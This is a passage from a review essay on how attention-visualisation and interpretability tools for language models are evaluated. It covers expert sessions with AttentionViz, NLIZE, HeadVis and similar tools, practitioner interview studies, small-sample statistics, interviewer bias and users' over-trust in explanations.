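Four experts took part in the second round, when the tool was ready. E2 and E3 returned, and E6, an interpretability researcher, and E7, a doctoral student in vision science, joined them. E4, who had hoped to catch a model "looking at the wrong thing", did not take part. In each session, Yeh and colleagues briefly demonstrated the tool, shared some of their own findings and asked for reactions. They then asked about strengths, weaknesses and possible extensions.

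E2 and E6 noticed on their own that many GPT-2 heads direct most of their attention to the first token. All four experts found this surprising. Vig had already described the pattern in 2019 and interpreted it as null attention, so it was not a new discovery or necessarily a model fault. Still, E2 and E6 found it without being told about it, which is good evidence that the display makes it visible.

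AttentionViz lets users hide the first token and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. This can reveal patterns that were too faint to see, but it can also make them look stronger than they are. If a head gives a weight of 0.96 to the first token, 0.03 to a second and 0.01 to a third, hiding the first changes the others to 0.75 and 0.25. A user who forgets the setting is on may think that the head gives most of its attention to the second token, when its actual weight is only 0.03.

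The developers found the other anomaly in GPT-2 when they coloured the points by norm and saw that queries and keys in many heads had very different lengths. The average query norm minus the average key norm was −4.59 in GPT-2 and 0.41 in BERT. None of the experts could explain the gap. E6 said, "It doesn't really make sense why queries and keys would have such different norms." Yeh and colleagues cite a later paper that identifies uncontrolled query and key norms as a cause of serious instability in training.

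Multiplying the queries by *c* and dividing the keys by it can remove the gap without changing any attention weight, so the gap alone is not an error in GPT-2's output. In the plots, however, short queries could form a tiny cluster in a loose cloud of keys regardless of the weights between them, so Yeh and colleagues added the rescaling step. This observation about the model led to a better tool, but it came from the developers themselves.

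Three of the experts noticed the spirals immediately and wondered how much of the shape came from word position alone. They suggested removing or changing the model's position information and redrawing the plots. For vision transformers, E7 proposed testing whether a patch of vertical stripes has the same attention pattern on a zebra as on an umbrella. These ideas are useful because an experiment could prove them wrong, but the paper does not report results for either.

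E3 doubted whether the plots were reliable, because projection distorts the data, and asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Yeh and colleagues report strong correlations between distance and dot product, but these were measured on the vectors before projection, so they don't show whether the plots are reliable. A better test would be to count how often the keys nearest to a query on the 2D plot also have the largest attention weights.

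Several experts considered the grid of all heads the most novel and valuable part of AttentionViz, but it was also the part most likely to overwhelm people. E2 found the tool easier to use than existing ones. E6 worried that so many heads and features might be too much and asked for a summary or a focus on a particular task. E7 wanted a quicker way to label the heads.

Nobody in these sessions had a faulty model to repair, so the sessions did not test whether the tools help with debugging. Yeh and colleagues call AttentionViz an exploratory tool and suggest that practical debugging might require support for testing hypotheses or for causal tracing, which identifies the internal states an output depends on.

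### NLIZE: changing the attention weights

AttentionViz users can look at attention weights but cannot change them. *NLIZE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019), which appeared online in 2018, lets users do both with a model for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model, the decomposable attention model of 2016, is older than the transformer. It uses a table of weights that match the words of one sentence with those of the other, rather than transformer-style attention heads.

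Users can adjust any of these weights with a slider and see whether the prediction changes. In one of the developers' examples, the first sentence is "A woman in a green jacket is drinking tea" and the second is "A woman is drinking green tea". The model wrongly predicted that the second follows from the first, and the display showed that it had matched the two occurrences of "green". When the developers set that weight to zero, the model gave the correct answer. In another example, the model failed to match "pile" with "heap" in two sentences about snow. Correcting the weight moved the prediction only to the borderline, so the developers suspected a problem in how the model represents the words. The display showed the matching problem in both cases, but the developers had to change the weights to find out how far it explained each error.

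Liu and colleagues met two language researchers weekly for about seven months while developing NLIZE. They thought these two were too familiar with the tool to spot its problems, so they recruited new people for the evaluation. They first demonstrated it to four visualisation researchers, who complained mainly that different types of prediction looked too similar, that the correct label was hard to recognise, and that the plots lacked legends. Liu and colleagues then gave the prediction types distinct colours, put a green rectangle around the correct label, and added legends.

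Five doctoral students in language processing then tried the revised version, each with 30 minutes to experiment after a demonstration. They often typed two similar sentences, looked at the attention and the prediction, changed a word or negated a sentence, and looked again. One student found a pair of sentences for which the model gave the right answer despite a wrong match. He also found a pair for which both the match and the answer were wrong. The answer stayed wrong after he corrected the match, so the bad match alone did not explain the error. Two examples cannot show how common such cases are, but they are more informative about debugging than a remark that the tool looks useful.

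The evaluation also exposed a problem that the developers did not fix. NLIZE measures the stability of a prediction by replacing words with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and calculating the share of altered sentence pairs that keep the same predicted label. Some of the synonyms are so obscure that the new sentence makes little sense. Suppose the label stays the same for 80 of 100 altered pairs, for a stability of 0.8. If 15 of the 20 label changes come from meaningless sentences, leaving these out would raise the score to 80 / 85, or about 0.94. A fault in the tool would therefore make the model look less stable than it is.

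### A rating study of long documents

In *Interactive Attention Model Explorer for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2020) collected ratings from a much larger group. They wanted to show attention between a short question and a long paragraph, where a heatmap becomes too big and lines between words become tangled. Their flow map keeps the text readable and adds a row of small rectangles, one for each word of the paragraph. Each rectangle's shade shows the largest attention weight between its word and any word of the question, and a line appears where a weight exceeds 0.5. The model was bi-directional attention flow, a question-answering network from 2016.

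The participants were students from various subjects, included regardless of their knowledge of language processing. After a short introduction, they saw four displays in random order, without knowing which was the new one, and rated each from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).

| Criterion | Highlighted text | Heatmap | Existing flow map | New flow map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 2.74 | 2.09 | 3.39 | 3.88 |
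| Overview | 2.30 | 3.33 | 2.91 | 4.09 |
| Alignment | 1.57 | 1.28 | 2.93 | 3.26 |

The random order and concealed authorship make these ratings more trustworthy than comments given directly to a developer. For alignment, though, the students rated how well the visual cues "mimic the judgment of deep learning models". They could not know how the model reached its judgement, so their ratings can only measure plausibility. The new design's lead over the next-best design on alignment was not statistically significant.

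Dong and colleagues report 61 participants, but the means and test results fit 69 sets of ratings. The tests also treat the ratings of different displays as coming from separate groups, although each student rated all four. These problems do not change which display had the highest averages, but they make the significance tests hard to rely on. More importantly, the students did not have to find an error in the model, so their preference supports the layout but is little evidence of its value for debugging.

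### Tools evaluated by their own developers

Developers publish many attention tools without a user study. Wang, Turko and Chau (2021) acknowledge in *Dodrio* that researchers have done little to evaluate such tools, and they plan a study of their own. *SANVis* (2019), on a tool for translation models, also lists evaluation by researchers as future work. The developers work through examples instead of reporting user feedback.

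Dodrio compares attention with grammar and with the words that matter to a prediction. It draws each head as a circle sized by the head's importance, which by default is the average of its largest attention weights. This average measures how concentrated the attention is, so a head that puts nearly all its weight on an irrelevant token would appear very important unless the calculation excluded such tokens. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT from 2019, almost every head scored close to 1, and Wang and colleagues concluded that all the heads were important. Participants in an expert session might have questioned the label "important".

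Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2020) used their tool, exBERT, to reproduce earlier findings about BERT, such as a head that links prepositions to their objects. exBERT combines a line display of attention with a search for similar uses of a word in an annotated collection of texts. The check is useful because a tool that paired weights with the wrong words would probably fail to reproduce known patterns. But it does not show how often exBERT would mislead someone looking for new patterns, since they chose the examples themselves.

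They also examined gender bias in GPT-2 with a sentence that begins "The man visited the nurse and told". GPT-2 gave "her" a probability of 90 percent as the next word and "him" only 6 percent. Replacing "nurse" with "doctor" raised "him" to 68 percent and lowered "her" to 18 percent. The attention patterns in the last three layers looked much the same for both sentences, so a user could easily have missed the bias in those attention displays, even though the predictions showed it.

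The display matched the error more closely in a case from *InterpreT* (Lal, Ma and colleagues, 2021). Lal and colleagues trained BERT to decide whether a pronoun refers to a given person and tested it on "Fred watched TV while George went out to buy groceries", followed by a sentence about what "he" did an hour later. When "he got back", the model correctly chose George. When "he got up", it accepted both Fred and George, although only Fred makes sense. In one head, "he" attended mainly to George in the first case and to both men in the second. Lal and colleagues did not alter this head, so it may have reflected the mistake without causing it.

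InTraVisTo is a more recent tool that displays a model's internal states and the flow of information between its parts, including attention. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) used it to study an error by Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a language model from 2023. Asked to reverse the number 13843234, the model answered 43234381 instead of 43234831. They found traces of the missing 8 near the end of the network and suspected that the model had computed the digit but failed to pass it on. When they inserted an 8 into an earlier internal state, the model put the digits in the right order but added an extra 3 at the end. This shows that the state can affect the answer, but it does not prove that the original error arose there. The paper includes no evaluation by users.

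### Kinds of feedback

The comments from these studies fall into five groups, and each calls for a different response from the developers.

| Kind of feedback | Example | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| New hypothesis | The spirals in AttentionViz may come from word position alone | Change the position information and compare the plots |
| Anomaly noticed | GPT-2 heads attend mostly to the first token | Check whether this affects the model's output |
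| Feature request | AttentionViz should accept users' own data | Decide whether it serves the tool's purpose, then test it |
| Doubt about the display | Projection may distort the plots | Measure the distortion |
| Reported fault fixed | NLIZE plots lacked legends | Check that new users now understand the plots |

Hypotheses and anomalies are the most relevant to model faults, but they are only a starting point. Surprise is a poor test of an anomaly because it depends on what the expert already knows. GPT-2's attention to the first token, for example, would not have surprised Vig.

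Feature requests are common and easy to mistake for approval. In the AttentionViz sessions, E3 wanted to run the model on new inputs, E2 wanted to measure the similarity between heads, and E6 wanted to measure how random a head's behaviour is. Such requests can also show what evidence is missing. E2 suggested using the tool on untrained or corrupted transformers, and the developers could have tested the tool this way by damaging a model on purpose and checking whether the experts noticed.

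One expert who evaluated *VisQA* called its statistics on attention heads "useful in theory, but less usable in practice", while the others said the statistics helped them see when a head was behaving unusually. The experts' main criticism was of how users select examples. A selection problem can hinder debugging even if every heatmap is correct, because users may never see the inputs on which the model fails.

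NLIZE is the only tool in this section with a clear record of faults that users reported and the developers then fixed. Three complaints led to three changes, and all concerned the legibility of the interface, not incorrect attention weights. Developers may have corrected more serious bugs before the sessions or left small repairs out of their papers. Participants also rarely compare a display with the raw numbers, so they are unlikely to notice when a plausible display shows the wrong data.

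### Older models and recent studies

Nearly all of this feedback and testing concerns models that were small even when the tools appeared. The exception is InTraVisTo's model, which has seven billion parameters.

| Tool | Models studied | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| NLIZE (2018) | Decomposable attention (2016) | Demonstration to four researchers, trials by five students |
| Flow map (2020) | Bi-directional attention flow (2016) | Ratings by students |
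| exBERT (2020) | BERT (2018), GPT-2 (2019) | Developers' examples |
| Dodrio (2021) | BERT (2018), DistilBERT (2019) | Developers' examples |
| InterpreT (2021) | BERT (2018), LIBERT, a version with added grammar (2020) | Developers' examples |
| VisQA (2021) | LXMERT, a vision-language model (2019), among others | Expert comments |
| AttentionViz (2023) | BERT (2018), GPT-2 (2019), the vision transformer ViT (2020) | Interviews with four experts |
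| InTraVisTo (2025) | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (2023) | Developers' examples |

No attention tool from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had an independent user study. In the closest recent work, *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) tested an interface they had built themselves. The interface highlights words in summaries of medical articles according to the attention weights of XLNet, a 2019 model trained to sort the articles by type of study. Five medical experts each classified 200 articles while seeing the model's prediction. After each article, they gave the highlighted words and the model's stated probability separate helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5.

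The probability received average ratings above 4, while the highlights averaged around 3 at best and often much less. For systematic reviews, which combine the results of earlier studies, coloured backgrounds averaged 2.58 and bars under the words 1.75. The bars scored lower even though people can generally compare lengths more accurately than shades of colour. The experts reported the least frustration when there were no highlights. Carvallo and colleagues think this may be because the experts were familiar with the ordinary interface.

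Attention could still be useful for debugging despite these ratings. The experts were asked to classify articles, and XLNet was so accurate on the test data that they would have had few errors to catch. Carvallo and colleagues also averaged the weights of all the heads in the last layer. If only one head had attended to the phrase "randomly assigned", the average could have hidden a pattern that a doctor would have found helpful.

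## Accounts of the tools in everyday work

People who use interpretability methods at work can report which ones they rely on and what gets in the way. Hong, Hullman and Bertini remarked in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) that little was known about how practitioners fit interpretability into their existing work. Later studies have filled part of this gap, but they rarely deal with attention visualisations. The closest account is by researchers at Anthropic, who describe using a tool they built.

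### What practitioners use and what stops them

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who had worked on explaining language-processing models, about two thirds of them in industry. Everyone used methods that measure how a prediction changes when the input is altered. Eight named SHAP and seven named LIME, two popular tools that estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. Only one person mentioned attention-based methods, as a supplement to these. Most of their projects involved classifying text, for which SHAP and LIME are well suited, so the interviewees may never have had a reason to try an attention display.

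Eleven of the 15 interviewees said that the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. Most wanted to justify a model's outputs to users, clients or regulators, and the summary of their answers lists debugging as a motive for only four. Interviewees also said that explanations take a lot of memory and computing time, that the usual methods become infeasible on large language models, and that some of the software is poorly maintained. They had no agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

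In *From Discovery to Adoption*, Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues (2023) studied 18 practitioners who work with text data at a large technology company to learn how people discover new interpretability methods and bring them into production work. The practitioners' tasks varied, but their difficulties were nearly identical. These difficulties came from formulating the problem, the social nature of the investigations, and the lack of standard practices across teams with different functions.

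A hypothetical example shows how such difficulties could stop someone from adopting a method. An engineer notices that a model for sorting customer messages mishandles refund requests. "Why does it do this?" is too vague for any tool to answer, so the engineer has to ask something narrower, perhaps whether any attention head connects "refund" with "not". The answer may depend on colleagues who know the training data, and the engineer must then convince a manager who has never seen an attention map. If every team records its findings differently, the next engineer may have to start again. A better display would help with few of these difficulties.

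Ashtari and colleagues also showed early design ideas to seven practitioners. They concluded that self-described experts are "perpetual intermediates" who, whatever their experience, benefit from regular teaching about interpretability methods as they work. Toolmakers therefore can't assume that the experts they recruit for a session will read the display correctly. However, all 18 practitioners worked for the same company, so shared software and procedures may explain why their difficulties were so similar. Three of the researchers had helped create the Language Interpretability Tool, a system for examining language models, so they had relevant experience but also a stake in the subject.

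### Over-trust in explanations

People may use their tools differently from how they describe them, so Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) combined interviews with observation and a survey in *Interpreting Interpretability*. The tools they studied explained models of tabular data, in which each row describes a person, rather than attention or language models. The results therefore apply to attention displays only by analogy, but they are some of the most detailed evidence of how professionals misread explanations.

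The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then built six of these problems into a task based on 1994 US census data, with a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists explored the data and the model and answered questions about them. Each had a printed tutorial and one of two interpretability tools.

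One tool displayed a *generalised additive model*, which adds up a separate function of each piece of information:

score = *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(education) + …

Users can plot each function separately to see, for example, how the score changes with age. The other tool was SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model gives the average person a 20 percent chance of a high income. Someone's age alone raises this to 30 percent, their education alone to 50 percent, and both together to 80 percent. Age adds 10 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 20. Education adds 30 or 50 points, for an average of 40. The two values add up to 60 points, the full difference between the average prediction and this person's.

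| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 10 percent of high earners had their age replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were separate | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant information | Two columns recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Working hours were in wide bands such as 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
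| Outdated data | A question asked whether the model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | A question asked for improvements based on 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average. They did best on the two questions they could answer from general knowledge of machine learning. They caught the four faults in the data in only 11 of 44 opportunities, even though Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

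The replaced ages produced a spike in the predictions at 38. One participant commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The display correctly showed a real fault, but the participant accepted the pattern as a fact about income. Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available, but two participants made little use of their tool, one of them after struggling to understand how SHAP calculated its scores.

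About half of the survey's 197 participants saw displays in which Kaur and colleagues had deliberately rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This resembles an attention display that pairs correct weights with the wrong words. Participants who saw the faulty displays were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were, so in effect they blamed the model for a fault in the tool. They were no more likely than the other participants to voice suspicions about the tool, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment.

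For each of the three types of plot, no more than 5.6 percent of participants could accurately describe the score axis, and about half did not understand it at all. Many thought it showed the model's predictions. Participants with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were more cautious about deploying the model.

Everyone in the sessions and the survey had a tool, so the results do not show whether the tools did more harm than good. The tasks also only imitated everyday work, and Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently over a longer period.

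*From Curiosity to Caution*, a more recent study by Naqvi, Balaji, Kaur and colleagues (2026), compared 12 experts and 11 novices in data science. All of them used SHAP on *Titanic* passenger data, which is again tabular. The novices tended to treat SHAP's output as the truth, while the experts checked it against their own analysis and often ignored it. On ten questions about the model and data, the novices scored 80.9 percent and the experts 74.2 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such small groups.

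Several experts blamed SHAP for problems in the data or the model, and only two correctly distinguished these from problems with the tool. This is the opposite of the mistake in the earlier survey. Even an expert's complaint about a tool may therefore stem from a fault in the data or the model.

Naqvi and colleagues had difficulty finding experts. They first recruited people who had scored highly on an online test of AI knowledge. In the interviews, the researchers found that most of them knew less than their scores indicated and were using generative AI during the session. They discarded this group and recruited again through university newsletters, professional groups and trusted contacts. Anyone who gathers feedback on an attention tool through an open online call could have the same problem.

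### HeadVis and its developers

Luger and colleagues published HeadVis in May 2026, with examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Like AttentionViz, it shows what an attention head does across many texts. The developers describe how they used it to investigate four heads, including where they got stuck. This makes their account more informative than a list of favourable comments, although they are reporting on their own tool.

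A user usually begins with a scatterplot of heads and picks one that is extreme on some measure. HeadVis then shows texts in which that head has large attention weights. The user can point at a token to see which others it attends to. If the words do not explain the link, HeadVis can break the score down into features like those in DECODE. A query is a sum of parts that come from the features at one position, and a key is a similar sum for another position, so their dot product is

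*q*·*k* = sum of *q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ over all pairs of features *i* and *j*

where *q*ᵢ is the part of the query from feature *i* and *k*ⱼ the part of the key from feature *j*. Suppose the query and key have two parts each, and the four products are 6, 1, 0.5 and −0.5. The score is 7, and one pair of features accounts for most of it. This helps to explain why the head chose a particular token. A similar calculation shows what information the head then copies.

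#### Fuzzy induction

An *induction head* continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", the head attends from the second "A" to "B" and predicts that "B" will follow again. Luger and colleagues looked for such heads with a score that measures attention when text repeats exactly. They found that some heads in the middle layers also respond to looser matches, such as translations, opposites or the same position in two lists.

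In one poem, the word "gleam" attended strongly to the line break after "dream". A user might have dismissed this as noise, since "gleam" had not appeared before. The breakdown into features showed that the head was matching the "ee" sound at the ends of lines and then copying the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. The developers noticed the link in the attention pattern, but they needed the features to explain it. Their score for exact repetition does not measure this looser behaviour.

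#### Line width

Earlier work had found that a head in an early layer helps the model keep track of how long a line of text is. In HeadVis, the developers saw from the attention patterns that it does three different things:

- **Line breaks:** it attends from one line break to a previous one, which is the behaviour already known.
- **Long words:** it connects the parts of a word that the model splits into several tokens, such as "interpret" and "ability".
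- **Years:** it connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776.

They then plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs, using a projection that preserves as much variation as possible. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in each plot. Luger and colleagues treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, not proof, because a projection can separate points along directions that do not affect the attention scores.

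The examples and the breakdown into features both suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the developers put one year after another into the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Someone who had looked only at "1776" and a few other dates would have described the behaviour correctly but got its limits wrong. Luger and colleagues do not explain the cut-off or report whether it causes errors.

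#### Answer selection

The third head was known for finding the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts where its attention was strongest contained such questions, and the attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing. Its queries, keys and outputs formed a continuous cloud in the plots, with no clusters to investigate.

The developers had to look at features to form any hypothesis about what the attention head did. In a multiple-choice question, a feature for "about to answer" matched one for "correct answer". They found similar matches in a dialogue and in a program that classifies the sentiment of text, but with entirely different features. In each case, the head seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and copy it. The developers also checked which features the head treats as similar to "correct answer", and found that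 many represented other kinds of relevant content.

Their best guess is that the head has one general behaviour, but they say they are not fully convinced. They had checked only a handful of examples, and "relevant content" is too loose a description to test, because almost anything the head attends to could count as relevant after the fact. A testable description would have to predict which token the head will attend to in a new text.

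#### Same-set suppression

The fourth head attends between places, people and sports teams. It seemed to attend to the item that did not belong, contrary to the obvious guess that it connects things that belong together. In one text, "Knicks" attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but "Nets", the team he is best known for, did not. The developers typed in their own sentences and found that "Madrid" attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, instead of Modrić, who did.

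They tested this with 185 constructed sentences, each of which listed five cities and claimed that all were in the same country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city, compared with about 20 percent expected by chance.

Comparing the vectors supported the same conclusion. Cosine similarity measures how similar the directions of two vectors are, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about 0 with those of foreign cities. Before the head transformed them, the vectors for a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head changes the similarity from positive to negative.

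The pattern was much less clear in ordinary texts. Some examples did not involve places, and others had no item that stood out. The developers returned to the strange link from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an "a" that carried information about Zambia. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as the hypothesis predicts. But the median weight with 51 other African countries was only 0.27, so most of the fall also occurred with a typical country that did not match. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but the effect of the match is smaller than the fall to 0.08 suggests. Luger and colleagues say they have probably isolated only part of what this head does.

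### What the HeadVis cases show about debugging

The developers got their ideas from the display but had to change the input to test them. With the series of years, they found a limit that the examples had hidden, and with the lists of cities, they confirmed a pattern that was hard to see in ordinary text. They never got as far as testing the answer-selection head this way.

However, the developers in all these investigations started by choosing a head and asking what it did, whereas someone debugging a model starts with a wrong answer and has to find the cause. If a model often miscalculated the ages of people born after 1986, the cut-off in the line-width head would be an obvious possible cause, but the user would still have to alter the head and see whether the errors changed. The tests in these four cases measured how inputs affect attention and did not check whether attention affects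 the model's answers.

Outside users would also find some of this work harder to repeat. The public version of HeadVis does not let them enter their own text, as the developers did to test the fourth head. It also lacks the function that ranks all heads by how strongly they connect two chosen tokens, which the developers used to find the source of the Zambia information. Researchers can add such functions or write separate code, but then their experience will depend partly on their programming skills.

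Luger and colleagues do not report a study with users from outside the project. They say that two of the heads would have been much harder to understand without the added functions, but they did not compare HeadVis with a simpler display or with ordinary code. They also do not say how many heads they examined without success. They chose the line-width head as an example because its behaviours separated cleanly, so it is weak evidence about a typical head. Four informative cases out of five attempts would be impressive, but if it took 200 attempts to find four, users should expect to spend most of their time on heads they cannot explain. A simple log of every head the developers opened, how long they spent on it and whether their explanation held up when tested would have shown how often they succeeded.

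## What qualitative feedback cannot establish

Most feedback on attention tools comes from fewer than ten people, who usually give it to the developers in person. Even accurate comments can mislead readers who use them to estimate, for example, how many users would struggle with a display or how much it would help them find a fault. Research on usability testing, interviews and AI explanations gives some idea of how large these errors can be.

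### Small samples

Suppose a problem in an attention display affects 20 percent of its intended users, and a developer tries the display on seven of them. Each user has a probability of 0.8 of avoiding the problem, so the probability that all seven avoid it is 0.8⁷, or about 0.21. If *p* is the share of users affected and *n* the number tested, the probability that at least one of them encounters it is

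1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.79

Seven users will usually reveal a common problem, but the probability that they reveal one affecting only 5 percent of users is 0.30.

If none of the seven complains, the developer may want to conclude that the problem is rare. To find out how common it could still be, we can look for the rate at which seven users without a complaint would be a 5 percent coincidence:

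(1 − *p*)⁷ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35

If the complaint rate were above 35 percent, the chance of hearing no complaints would be less than 1 in 20. The developer can therefore rule out rates above 35 percent with 95 percent confidence, but can't rule out lower ones. With four users, the number of experts who tried the finished AttentionViz, the limit is 53 percent. Lowering it to 5 percent would require 59 users without a complaint.

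Both calculations assume that the participants are a random sample of the intended users and that one person's experience does not affect another's. Expert sessions rarely meet these conditions. Most of the researchers who tried the vision transformer tool, for example, had helped plan it, so they were unlikely to have a newcomer's problems. The calculations also assume that people who have a problem notice and mention it. Someone who misreads a display usually doesn't know it, so a lack of complaints doesn't limit how high the rate of misreading could be.

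Usability researchers have long defended small tests. In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) examined 11 studies and found that the number of problems discovered grew predictably with the number of testers. Later researchers usually express the model as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the expected share of all problems that a test with *n* users will find, where *p* is the average probability that one user reveals a given problem. For products with several kinds of users, Nielsen (2000) recommended testing three or four people from each group if there are two groups, and three from each if there are more.

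This advice makes sense for developers who want to find problems, fix them and test again. Following it does not show how many users have each problem, and averaging across problems can make a test look more thorough than it is. Suppose half of a tool's problems each affect 50 percent of users and the other half each affect 5 percent. The average is 27.5 percent, so the formula predicts that seven users will find 89 percent of the problems. They would actually find about 99 percent of the common problems and 30 percent of the rare ones, or 65 percent overall.

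### Interviewer effects

When developers ask people about their own tool, participants may favour it because they want to help. Psychologists call the cues that reveal what an experimenter hopes for *demand characteristics*. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured the effect of these cues in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (human-computer interaction). They interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, India, of whom 250 drove auto rickshaws and 200 were students at an elite scientific institute.

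In the first experiment, 200 of the men watched the same 21-second music video on two identical phones. The interviewer said that one phone used her new video player, then asked which looked better or whether they looked the same. Of the 200, 103 chose her phone, 41 chose the other and 56 saw no difference, a ratio of 2.5 to 1 among those with a preference. The ratio was highest, at 5 to 1, when a foreign interviewer spoke to drivers through a translator. It was lowest when a local interviewer spoke to students, at 1.7 to 1, a result that could be due to chance.

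In the second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one clip visibly worse by reducing its resolution and halving its frame rate. The interviewer presented the poor clip as her own work or did not associate herself with either clip. Each row of the table represents 50 people.

| Participants | Poor clip presented as the work of | Preferred poor clip | Preferred good clip | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
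| Students | Nobody | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | Foreign interviewer | 10 | 38 | 2 |
| Drivers | Nobody | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers | Foreign interviewer with translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |

Participants also gave detailed reasons for their choices. One student who had watched two identical clips called the interviewer's version "somewhat smoother and less pixelated". Dell and colleagues concluded that participants seemed to believe what they said and were not just being polite. Precise technical praise from an expert is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

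The experts who try attention tools probably resemble the students more than the drivers, since they are often colleagues of the developers and know the technology. Most of the students still chose the better clip when there was a real difference. The study took place in one city, with only male participants and two female interviewers, so the exact ratios may not apply elsewhere. But if people tend to favour the interviewer's product, a complaint made directly to the developer deserves more weight than a compliment.

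Dell and colleagues recommend that interviewers distance themselves from the design and ask factual questions where possible. Instead of asking "Is this view clear?", someone testing an attention display could ask "Which word does this head attend to most?" and check the answer against the raw weights.

### Opinion and performance

Even a sincere opinion of a tool may be a poor predictor of how well someone performs with it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. A *proxy task* is a simpler substitute for the activity a tool is meant to support. Their simulated AI judged from photographs of 24 meals whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients. It was right 75 percent of the time and explained each decision with either four photographs of similar meals or a list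 of the main ingredients it had recognised.

In the proxy task, 183 people saw the meal's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 65 other people saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation and made their own decision about the meal. Everyone used both types of explanation.

| Measure | Proxy task: similar meals | Proxy task: ingredients | Real task: similar meals | Real task: ingredients |
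|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | – | – | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | – | – | 63% | 48% |

Users' preference reversed between the tasks, so a developer who had run only the proxy task would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what users want. The ratings from the real task would also have misled a developer who cared about errors, because people preferred the ingredient lists but were less likely to answer correctly with them when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

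The ratings were partly right. People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than a group of 19 who saw only its recommendations, and they also gave more correct answers (74 percent against 68 percent). But the ratings did not predict which type of explanation would help people resist a mistake. This is a serious failure for a debugging tool, because its users are looking for mistakes.

Asking an expert to describe what an attention head does is also a proxy task. It forces the expert to study the display, whereas an engineer with a faulty model can ignore it or glance at it. Thinking aloud may have a similar effect. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made participants examine them more carefully. The group was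 small and mostly graduate students, so other differences could explain the result. If the researchers are right, think-aloud sessions show how people reason when they study a display closely, which may be more closely than they would at work.

### Trust without scrutiny

Two later experiments examined what makes people trust an explanation. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied chain-of-thought explanations, in which a model sets out its reasoning step by step. The explanations were for moral judgements about 400 scenarios, each with an image and a short text. The researchers took sound explanations and altered some by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 online participants read one explanation, said whether it contained an error, and rated their agreement with the judgement and their trust in the system.

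| Explanation | Participants who reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust correlated closely with agreement (0.82). People who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12 on average, almost the same as for a sound explanation, while those who noticed one rated it at 1.99. A confident tone made people less likely to report an error (40.5 percent, against 47.0 percent for a neutral tone) but did not change their trust. These percentages appear to include responses to sound explanations, so part of the difference may come from fewer false alarms.

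Park and colleagues caution that the results do not show that agreement causes people to read less carefully. The influence could run the other way, since finding an error gives people a reason to reject the conclusion. Participants were also not especially gullible, as their average trust was below the midpoint of the scale even for sound explanations. The results show more clearly that a high trust rating may mean only that someone liked the answer and noticed nothing wrong.

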